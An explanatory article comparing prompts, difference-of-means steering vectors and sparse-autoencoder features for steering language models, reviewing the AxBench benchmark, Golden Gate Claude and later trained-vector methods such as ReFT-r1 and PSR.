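# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features, dense vectors and prompts: how they compare

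## How prompts, steering vectors and dictionary features work

Steering a language model means changing its output in a chosen way without retraining it. The usual method is to write an instruction in the prompt. People with access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can also add a fixed vector to them while the model generates text, or strengthen or weaken features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rewrites the activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts it should contain.

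Since 2024 many researchers have hoped that these dictionary directions would control models better than directions computed from labelled examples, or than plain instructions. Steering with a dictionary entry is almost the same operation as adding a vector, and much of the argument is about where the vector should come from.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2-XL, a small, old model used in early steering experiments, each list has 1,600 numbers. Most steering work uses activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model turns this total into probabilities for the next token.

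An edit to this stream at one layer stays in the running total, so every later layer receives it. Information flows only forward along the text, so an edit at one token can change what follows it but nothing before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this forward flow with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later.

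An activation with 1,600 numbers is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. Steering by activations assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. If formality is a direction, then pushing an activation along it should make the text more formal. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. The paper pairs it with a second hypothesis, superposition, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Some researchers dispute the linear hypothesis as a general account, but the methods below only need it to hold well enough for the concept being steered.

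### Steering with a prompt

A prompt needs no access to activations. In the procedure Jørgensen and Hansen follow, a second language model receives a concept, such as baseball, and writes an instruction for the steered model that includes the words "must always incorporate the concept of baseball into your responses". The experimenters put this instruction before the user's request.

The instruction still works through activations, since its tokens influence the activations of every token after them, but the writer can't directly set how much those activations change. The writer can ask for baseball "in passing" or "constantly", with little in between. Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that the prompt can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models specifically to follow instructions. That training may well explain why prompts do so well, but it is no reason for someone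 who wants control to leave them out of the comparison.

### Steering vectors from labelled examples

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For one vector, they ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted one from the other, and added the scaled difference to the activations for a new text. With this vector, the model continued "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

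A single pair is a noisy basis, though. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but they also differ in spelling, frequency and the phrases they tend to occur in, and the subtraction keeps all of it. The standard remedy is to average over many examples. Let $D^+$ be a set of examples that have the concept and $D^-$ a set that lack it, and let $a(s)$ be the activation at the chosen layer for example $s$. The difference-of-means vector is

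$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{s \in D^+} a(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{s \in D^-} a(s).$$

Whatever the two sets share on average cancels out. Whatever separates them stays in, including any accidental difference that the experimenter failed to balance. To steer, one adds a multiple of $v$ to each activation $h$ while the model generates:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept.

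The name and details of this recipe vary between papers. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reads the activation at the last token of each example. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of steering methods, averages the activations over all tokens and calls the result DiffMean. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews several ways to build a steering vector and still chooses the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported.

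Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) describe the version known as CAA in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each pair of prompts repeats the same multiple-choice question, ending once with the answer letter for the behaviour they wanted and once with the letter for its opposite. They read the activation at the answer letter, averaged the difference between the two activations in each pair over the whole dataset, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction or modification).

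They also compared the vectors with system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, they measured the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour. For corrigibility, this was 0.57 with no steering, 0.79 with a prompt asking for the behaviour, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. For a preference for immediate reward, it was 0.81 with the prompt and 0.66 with the vector. The vector alone beat the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours, though for sycophancy it moved the score slightly in the wrong direction. The combination scored highest on five. With only 50 test questions per behaviour and one vector strength, these results are weak evidence for ranking the two methods, but better evidence that their effects can add to each other.

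Panickssery and colleagues found that steering with large multipliers degraded the model's free-form answers, according to both human readers and GPT-4, so they kept the multipliers in a moderate range.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

The order is reversed with an SAE, which first learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations. Researchers then try to find out what each direction represents.

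The SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes an activity $z_i$ for each feature $i$ in the dictionary:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned direction and $b_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' decoder directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activity, together with a fixed learned vector $b$:

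$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The penalty includes the lengths $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activity and stretching every decoder direction to match.

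In one variant, used for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the encoder sets a feature's activity to zero if it is below a learned threshold, and the penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their activities. The decoder is unchanged.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34 million features. "Sparse" refers to how few features are active at once, which was fewer than 300 on an average token. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

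After training, a feature has no name, only a number in a list. To label it, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and describe what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline in which language models write and score the descriptions. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a proposed description fitted about 1,000 texts that activated a feature. For the four features they examined this way, the description fitted well when the feature was strongly active and less well when it was weakly active. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that a name based on the strongest examples can therefore mislead.

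### What clamping does to an activation

Templeton and colleagues steered by clamping, which means setting a feature's activity to a chosen value while the model runs. They kept the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction alone would damage it even without steering.

Keeping the error also makes the arithmetic simple. Take one feature with activity $z$ and decoder direction $d$ on some token. Write $r$ for everything that the decoder's other terms contribute and $e$ for the reconstruction error. Then

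$$x = r + z d + e.$$

Clamping the feature to $\alpha$ replaces $z$ with $\alpha$ and leaves $r$ and $e$ alone:

$$x' = r + \alpha d + e = x + (\alpha - z)\,d.$$

The rest of the SAE has dropped out, leaving only the addition of a vector, $d$, in an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. Although the list of feature activities is sparse, $d$ itself is dense, like a difference-of-means vector, and its entries are generally all nonzero.

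Suppose activations had two numbers, with $x = (1, 2)$, $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = 1.5$. Clamping to 5 adds $3.5d = (2.1, 2.8)$ and gives $(3.1, 4.8)$, while adding $5d$ gives $(4, 6)$. On a token where the feature is inactive, $z$ is 0 and the two operations give the same result. If $z$ is already 5, clamping does nothing, and if $z$ is 8, clamping lowers it to 5.

In practice, clamping a feature often differs little from adding a constant vector. Any given feature is inactive on most tokens, and Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features beyond the range seen in ordinary text to get interesting effects. They suspected this was because a feature normally occurs together with related ones, while they changed only one. Their settings typically ran from −10 to 10 times the feature's maximum activity. Clamping to 10 times the maximum adds $d$ scaled by 9 to 10 times the maximum on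 any token where the feature is within its normal range, so it is nearly constant addition. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token endlessly.

Where clamping differs from addition, it has the advantage of accounting for how much of the target behaviour is already present, to the extent that $z$ measures that behaviour well. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises constant addition for ignoring this, since the same $\alpha$ can then give different results in different contexts. But clamping doesn't require an SAE, because one can hold activations at a set value along any fixed direction, including a difference-of-means vector. SAE features can also be used without clamping. Wu and colleagues simply add the decoder direction in their main SAE baseline, so their comparison is between directions, with the same operation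 applied to each.

### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

Hopes for feature steering come largely from one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. If a user asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to the company's page *Golden Gate Claude*. Anthropic contrasted the method with system prompts and fine-tuning and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

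The edit changed only one feature, but most replies mentioned the bridge, whether or not it was relevant to the question. The demonstration showed that a feature found without labels can have a strong and recognisable effect on what a model writes. It did not compare the feature with a vector or a prompt, so it could not show that features do this better.

In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues compared features with difference-of-means vectors on seven concepts for which feature steering had already worked. They built each vector from the few examples they had used to find the corresponding feature, and tuned the steering strengths by hand. For two concepts, the vectors steered about as well as the features. For the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the features gave useful results. Choosing these concepts heavily favours the features, and a few examples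 are a poor basis for an average. The researchers warned that other vectors might do as well or better with more data. They expected features to be valuable mainly for finding abstractions that nobody had thought to look for.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Data and training | Control of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text input only | None | The wording |
| Difference-of-means vector | Reading and editing activations | Examples with and without the concept | The multiplier $\alpha$ |
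| SAE feature | Reading and editing activations | A trained SAE for the layer, and a rule for picking the feature | The clamped value, or a multiplier |

Both kinds of vector require access to a model's activations, so anyone who can reach a model only through a chat window cannot use them. Outsiders could not repeat the bridge experiment on Claude itself, so Louapre (2025) turned to open-source models to reproduce it in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*.

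Labelled examples are cheap. Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept, and since a language model could write one for less than $0.00006, a full set costs under a cent. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in less than five minutes on one GPU. An SAE costs far more to train, but it only has to be trained once and provides millions of candidate directions. The remaining work is feature selection, which means deciding which candidate represents the desired concept. An SAE has its clearest advantage when nobody yet knows which concept to collect examples of. When the concept is known, some other benefit has to justify the SAE's cost, and its supporters have usually named precision and interpretability.

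### Precision and interpretability as testable claims

Precision means producing the intended change with few other changes in the output, called off-target effects, including lost fluency or ability. Turner and colleagues checked their wedding vector for these effects. It made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings and left its predictions on unrelated sentences about as good as before.

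The comparison has to hold the strength of the intended effect equal. Wu and colleagues found that with every activation-based method they tried, increasing the strength made the model comply less well with the user's request, so any direction will look precise if the steering is weak enough. Using the same $\alpha$ for two methods doesn't make their effects equal, because vectors differ in length and models are more sensitive along some directions than others. A fair test runs each method over a range of strengths, finds the settings that produce the same intended effect, and measures the damage at those settings. A prompt has no adjustable strength, so the test matches the vectors to whatever effect the prompt achieves.

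For the purpose of control, a method is interpretable if its label predicts what steering will do. Having a label is not enough, since all three methods have one. A prompt can be read, and a difference-of-means vector is named after the examples used to compute it. A dictionary feature's label is a hypothesis, formed after training, about which inputs activate the feature. Because steering changes outputs, the label may not predict its effect, and whether it does has to be tested.

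Sometimes a feature's label is enough to predict the effect of steering with it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, and on divisions by zero and invalid inputs, but inactive on spelling mistakes in English prose. They labelled it a code-error feature. On correct code, clamping the feature to 3 times its maximum activation made the model produce an error message for a bug that wasn't there. On faulty code, clamping it to −5 times the maximum made the model give the output that the program would have had without the bug.

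A chosen example like this shows that labels can predict effects, but finding out how often they do requires tests on features that weren't selected for working well. Paulo and colleagues offer one such measure, intervention scoring, which rates how well a description accounts for the effects of intervening on a feature. They report that it can explain features that scores based on activating text miss. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a more direct test, small and preliminary, in which a language model had to pick the feature that would steer from a group of similar-looking candidates. Given only the most strongly activating texts, the model did little better than chance.

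## The AxBench comparison on 500 concepts

For AxBench, a benchmark published in January 2025, Wu and colleagues took concepts from the labels of randomly sampled SAE features, so the features weren't selected for how well they steer. They steered towards each concept with about a dozen methods and had a judge model, a language model that grades the output of others, score the responses. Prompting scored highest. The SAE features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting, and also lower than difference-of-means vectors.

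### How the benchmark works

The labels belong to features in Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They intervened at layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. Each of the four settings has its own SAE and therefore its own list of 500 concepts.

Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept. A difference-of-means vector needs only the model's average activations on each half, while the fine-tuning methods learn from the examples through repeated small adjustments. The prompt and the main SAE baseline use none of the examples. The prompt needs the concept's name, and the SAE baseline uses the feature that the name came from.

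To test steering, Wu and colleagues drew 10 instructions for each concept from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of ordinary user requests. They ran the activation-based methods at 14 steering strengths, chose the best strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. Five responses are too few to measure performance on a single concept well, but 500 concepts give 2,500 responses per setting, which is enough for a reliable average. Choosing among 14 strengths based on five responses is less reliable, and this probably lowers scores most for methods that work only in a narrow range of strengths.

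The judge gives each response three marks of 0, 1 or 2. One is for the presence of the concept ($c$), one for following the instruction ($i$) and one for fluency ($f$). The score is their harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or 0 if any of the marks is 0. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$. A fluent answer to the user's question that never touches on the concept gets 0, as does a stream of baseball words that ignores the question.

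A response can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because every nonzero score is between 1 and 2, the share of responses with a nonzero score must be between half the average score and the full average. An average of 0.165 means that between 8% and 17% of responses showed the concept, addressed the instruction and were readable, all at least to some extent.

AxBench also tests detection, the ability to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Each activation-based method scores every token and combines the scores into one for the whole text. (One section of the preprint describes this step as taking the maximum, and another describes it as taking the mean.) For the prompt baseline, a language model rates the text. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector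 gives 1.

### The scores

Two methods in the table, LoRA and LoReFT, are forms of fine-tuning. LoRA learns a small change to the model's weights. LoReFT belongs to a family of methods that, as *On representation steering* explains, leave the weights unchanged and learn an edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 with the benchmark. A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction to separate the two sets of examples.

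| Method | Average detection AUROC | Average steering score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
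| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

By the reasoning above, at most 24% of the responses steered with difference-of-means vectors avoided a zero mark, against at most 17% for SAE features. Both results are poor. The simple vector did beat the SAE, which is the kind of result AxBench is often remembered for, but it was far behind the prompt. Much of its lead over the SAE also depends on the layer. At layer 10 of the small model it scored 0.297 to the SAE's 0.177, while at layer 31 of the large one the two were nearly level.

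Prompting's lead comes mostly from results on the larger model. On the 2B model, LoReFT did about as well as prompting. At layer 20, the prompt's score was almost 50% higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while the SAE's score rose only from 0.151 to 0.191. The larger model may be better at following instructions, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the two models were tested on different concept lists.

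Wu and colleagues also counted how often each method beat the SAE feature, but their preprint gives inconsistent win rates. They are 61.6% for difference-of-means vectors and 88.0% for ReFT-r1 in the text, but 58.7% and 81.8% in the table. The ranking is the same either way. The abstract of the published conference version gives no win rates, but it repeats that prompting steers best and that SAEs are not competitive on either task.

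### How ReFT-r1 learns its vector

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) learns a single vector $w$ per concept and uses it both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. Steering with the trained vector is the same operation as steering with a difference-of-means vector, so any difference in their scores must come from the direction and its calibration.

Each training step starts from an instruction and a response that contains the concept. The model reads both, and at the chosen layer the method computes an activity for every token:

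$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w).$$

It then averages the $k$ largest activities and adds $w$, scaled by that average, to the activation at every token:

$$h_j' = h_j + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l \in \mathrm{Top}k} a_l\Big)\, w.$$

The model continues its computation with these edited activations and assigns a probability to each token $y_t$ of the response to the instruction $x$. Training adjusts $w$, and nothing else in the model, to reduce

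$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \sum_{j \notin \mathrm{Top}k} a_j.$$

Suppose a text has five tokens with activities 0, 0.2, 3, 1 and 0, and $k$ is 2. The two largest activities average 2, so every token receives $2w$. The other three sum to 0.2, so the penalty is $0.2\lambda$. The first term of the loss is lower when $w$ makes the response with the concept more likely. The second is lower when activity is near zero on all but a few tokens, and the same kind of penalty makes an SAE sparse.

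Computing a difference-of-means vector doesn't involve checking what it does to the output. ReFT-r1 optimises for the output directly, and its average steering score is more than twice as high (0.543 versus 0.239), while the two methods' detection scores are almost the same.

The activities computed in the reading step provide a detector, but they seem to contribute little to ReFT-r1's steering score. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trained a plain constant vector to make the same responses likely, without the activities or the top-$k$ average. At layer 20, this vector scored 0.504 on the 2B model and 0.633 on the 9B model, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1.

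Wu and colleagues also trained and released dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and difference-of-means vectors as large as those of SAEs. This weakens the argument that only an SAE can supply directions in bulk. At the earlier figure of less than a cent per concept, labelled data for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. But somebody still has to write down the concepts, and AxBench got its concepts from SAE labels.

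### Why a good detector can steer badly

The SAE baseline could have failed because it used the wrong features. A feature's label can be wrong, and another feature in the same dictionary may fit the concept better. Wu and colleagues checked this with a variant called SAE-A, which scored each feature by how well it separated the labelled training examples for a concept and used the one with the highest AUROC.

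This raised the average AUROC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. So the dictionaries did contain features that respond to these concepts, but the labels had often led to the wrong ones. The average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Detection uses a feature's encoder direction, while steering adds its decoder direction, so selecting a feature by its AUROC tests only the encoder direction. A feature that activates on gambling words in the input may not make the model write about gambling, because later layers could use it for something else, such as identifying the speaker.

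Nor is the gap peculiar to SAEs. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method, at 0.940, and steered worse than the SAE, at 0.098. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers that normally rise and fall together, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Suppose the concept raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second alone. The difference of means is $\delta = (1, 0)$. If the noise is Gaussian, the direction that best separates the two sets is

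$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta \;\propto\; (1, -0.9), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The classifier can use the second number to estimate how much of the first is shared noise, so subtracting it gives a better detector. But steering along the detector's direction lowers the second number, which the concept itself never does, and produces an activation that would rarely occur in ordinary text. The example shows that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. It doesn't establish that this is what went wrong with the AxBench probes.

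The SAE-A result has two possible explanations. The dictionaries may have had no features that steered well towards these concepts, or they may have had such features but selecting by detection missed them. AxBench can't distinguish between the two because it never selected features by their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen defend the second explanation in what they call a partial rebuttal, arguing that well-selected and well-labelled features can match LoRA.

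### Was the test fair to SAEs?

Taking the concepts from SAE labels helps the SAE only if the labels are accurate. Each concept on the list has a feature in the dictionary that some labeller associated with it, which a list drawn up by users would not guarantee. But if a feature responds to something narrower than its label, or to something else entirely, the SAE baseline is still scored on that feature, while the difference-of-means vector and ReFT-r1 learn from examples written to fit the label. The jump in detection under SAE-A suggests that this happened often. This can be read as a failure of the labels rather than the features, but either way it makes steering by label less reliable for users.

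I think the kind of concept tested is the most serious limitation for anyone interested in behaviour. Many of the labels name a topic or a type of word. Wu and colleagues included a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and doesn't use their order or the model's activations. It reached an average AUROC of 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A. If counting words is enough to detect most of the concepts, then steering towards them largely means getting certain words into an answer. That is reasonable to test, but it is quite different from making a model more honest or less sycophantic, and the methods could rank differently on those tasks.

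Google had trained the SAEs for the 2B model on its base version, before instruction tuning, but Wu and colleagues applied them to the tuned version. An SAE trained on one version of a model may fit another less well. This mismatch doesn't explain the low scores, though, because the SAEs averaged 0.164 over the two 2B settings and only 0.166 over the two 9B settings, which didn't have this problem.

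The scoring rule also favors consistency. Because a zero on any of the three marks makes the whole score zero, a method that always adds a faint trace of the concept does better than one that adds a lot of it half the time and nothing otherwise. Marks of 1, 2 and 2 on every response average 1.5, while alternating between 2, 2, 2 and 0, 2, 2 averages 1. This suits people who want reliable control. However, a method with a low average can still work very well on a minority of concepts, which matters if one can tell in advance which concepts those are.

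### Vectors that imitate a prompt

If prompts steer better than vectors, one can try to find out what a prompt does to the activations and copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte do this by treating the prompt itself as a form of activation steering. They take a response that fits the steering instruction and run the model over it twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without. The response is the same in both runs, so any difference between the activations at a given token comes from the instruction:

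$$\Delta_j = h_j^{\text{with instruction}} - h_j^{\text{without}}.$$

Steering with a constant vector assumes that $\Delta_j$ is the same at every token. But when Heyman and Vandeputte prompted a small Llama model to be sycophantic, the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The strong changes tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards flattery or away from it.

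Their replacement for the prompt, which they call PSR, keeps a fixed direction $v$ but lets the strength depend on the activation:

$$h_j' = h_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_j + b)\,v.$$

A PSR has the same parts as one SAE feature, with $w$ and $b$ as the encoder and $v$ as the decoder direction, but it is trained to reproduce the effect of an instruction rather than to reconstruct activations.

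Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSRs with two objectives. One minimises the squared difference between the activations produced by the PSR and by the prompt, at the edited layer and all later ones. The other makes the steered response more likely without matching activations, much as ReFT-r1 does. They also jointly trained versions that intervene at every layer, with separate directions for each.

The all-layer version closely reproduces the prompt's activations. On the sycophancy questions, from about layer 10 onwards, it came closer to them than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. By contrast, a constant vector at a single layer moved that layer's activations further from the prompt's than they were without steering, and later layers brought them only partly back.

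### What the newer vectors score

Heyman and Vandeputte ran their methods on the two layer-20 settings of AxBench. They compared them with RePS, which trains a vector with a preference objective, and HyperSteer, in which a second network generates the intervention from the user's request and the steering instruction.

| Method | Layers edited | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |
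| SAE feature | One | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | One | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS vector | One | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Constant vector, trained to match the prompt's activations | One | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, trained to match the prompt's activations | One | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| PSR, trained on the responses | One | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| HyperSteer | – | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Constant vectors, trained to match the prompt's activations | All | 0.783 | 1.053 |
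| PSR, trained to match the prompt's activations | All | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On the 9B model, adding a constant vector at one layer scored 0.322 when the vector was a difference of means and 0.903 when it was trained. Both vectors were added in the same way during generation, so the original AxBench scores reflect how people computed their vectors more than what adding a vector can achieve. The same applies to SAE features, which are also vectors added at one layer.

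Varying the strength from token to token has a less consistent effect. With the single-layer vector, it made no difference on the 9B model and a modest difference on the 2B model. With edits at all layers, it helped on both. The best training objective also depends on the model. For single-layer steering of the 9B model, matching activations worked much better than training on the responses, but it worked much worse for the 2B model.

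None of the single-layer methods in the table beat the prompt, but the all-layer PSR did on both models. It scored higher than the prompt for the concept and lower for relevance to the user's request, which is Heyman and Vandeputte's name for the instruction-following mark. On the 2B model, its average concept mark was 1.064, against 0.719 for the prompt in their own run, and its relevance mark was 1.427, against 1.760. On the 9B model, its concept mark was 1.202, against 1.055, and its relevance mark was 1.743, against 1.858. PSR still had the higher overall score because its higher concept marks raised the harmonic mean more than its lower relevance marks reduced it.

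A closer test of precision compares methods that produce the same amount of the concept. On the 9B model, the single-layer constant vector and the prompt had nearly equal concept scores (1.043 and 1.055), but the prompt did less damage to relevance and fluency. The vector scored 1.492 for relevance, well below the prompt's 1.858, and slightly lower for fluency.

The AxBench training data also complicates the comparison with prompting, because its responses came from a language model stronger than the Gemma models. A trained vector can pick up some of that model's skill at working a concept into an answer, while a prompted Gemma model relies only on its own ability. This may explain some of the PSR's lead.

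Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks steering methods, puts HyperSteer first with an average of 0.917 and prompting second with 0.894. HyperSteer's average covers only the two layer-20 settings, while prompting's covers all four. Prompting averages 0.903 on the layer-20 settings, so HyperSteer's lead is small. The page labels its steering metric a win rate, but HyperSteer scores 1.091 on the 9B model and a win rate can't exceed 1. The numbers are the usual scores from 0 to 2. On the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues keep with their code, RePS beats prompting in one setting, layer 10 of the 2B model, by 0.756 to 0.698, and trails in the other three.

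Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination, traits that are harder to reduce to vocabulary. They adjusted each vector's strength until its responses were as coherent as the prompted ones. Difference-of-means vectors then reached trait scores of 28.9, 30.2 and 34.8 out of 100 on the three models, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompts and 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 for the all-layer PSR. The PSR beat prompts by about one point on two models and by 12.3 points on the third, and it beat difference-of-means vectors by at least 49 points on all three. The experiment did not include an SAE.

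Prompts kept a clearer advantage on formatting instructions, such as answering in a given format or without commas. The 9B Gemma model followed these instructions 85.7% of the time with a prompt and 71.9% with the all-layer PSR trained on responses. On three smaller or older models, the two methods were within four points of each other. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a vector for a single attribute cannot represent. Combining the two methods worked better than the prompt alone on all four models. On Mistral 7B, adding the single-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5% but lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5.

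## Replies to AxBench that choose better features

AxBench did not show whether the SAE dictionaries lacked features that steer well or whether choosing features by label or by detection had missed them. Critics of the benchmark argue that the text that activates a feature is weak evidence of what the feature does to the output, and that choosing features better closes most of the gap between SAEs and methods trained on labelled data.

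### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly track patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which mainly make particular tokens more likely to come next. The paper scores each feature separately for each role.

Both scores start from the feature's decoder direction. Arad and colleagues normalise it and multiply it by the matrix that turns a model's final activation into token predictions. This technique, called the logit lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a number. The 20 tokens with the highest numbers form a list $\ell$, which they treat as the feature's expected effect on the output.

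For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where it is most active. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that appear on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature, adding 10 times the activity of whichever feature is most active at that point. They then find the token from $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

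$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

On a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{normal}}$ is close to zero, so a single run of the model is enough. The rank also has little effect, because the token in position $r$ can't have a probability above $1/r$. Any token with a noticeable probability is therefore near the top, where the bracketed factor is almost 1. The output score is then roughly the probability of the most likely token on the list after amplification. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and "hair" comes third with probability 0.2, then $P$ is $0.99997 \times 0.2$, or about 0.2.

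Two features from Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. A layer 8 feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A layer 22 feature, with forms of "hair" at the top of its list, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

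Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of the 2B and 9B models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Layer 20, one of the two layers AxBench tested on the 9B model, is just before the midpoint, where these results predict few good steering features.

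Other researchers have found the same mismatch with different methods. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied 215 features with reliable descriptions of both the text that activates them and the tokens they promote. For 70.7% of these features, the two descriptions expressed different concepts. One feature activated on mentions of tourism but promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares activation-based scores with measured steering effects. Among directions chosen for their large scores, 21% to 50% had a steering effect with the opposite sign to the score, depending on the setting.

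### What the output score gains on AxBench

Arad and colleagues first tested their filter by counting how often tokens from $\ell$ appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Keeping random sets of features of the same size did not change the average. This test is partly circular because the output score already measures whether amplifying a feature makes a token from $\ell$ likely.

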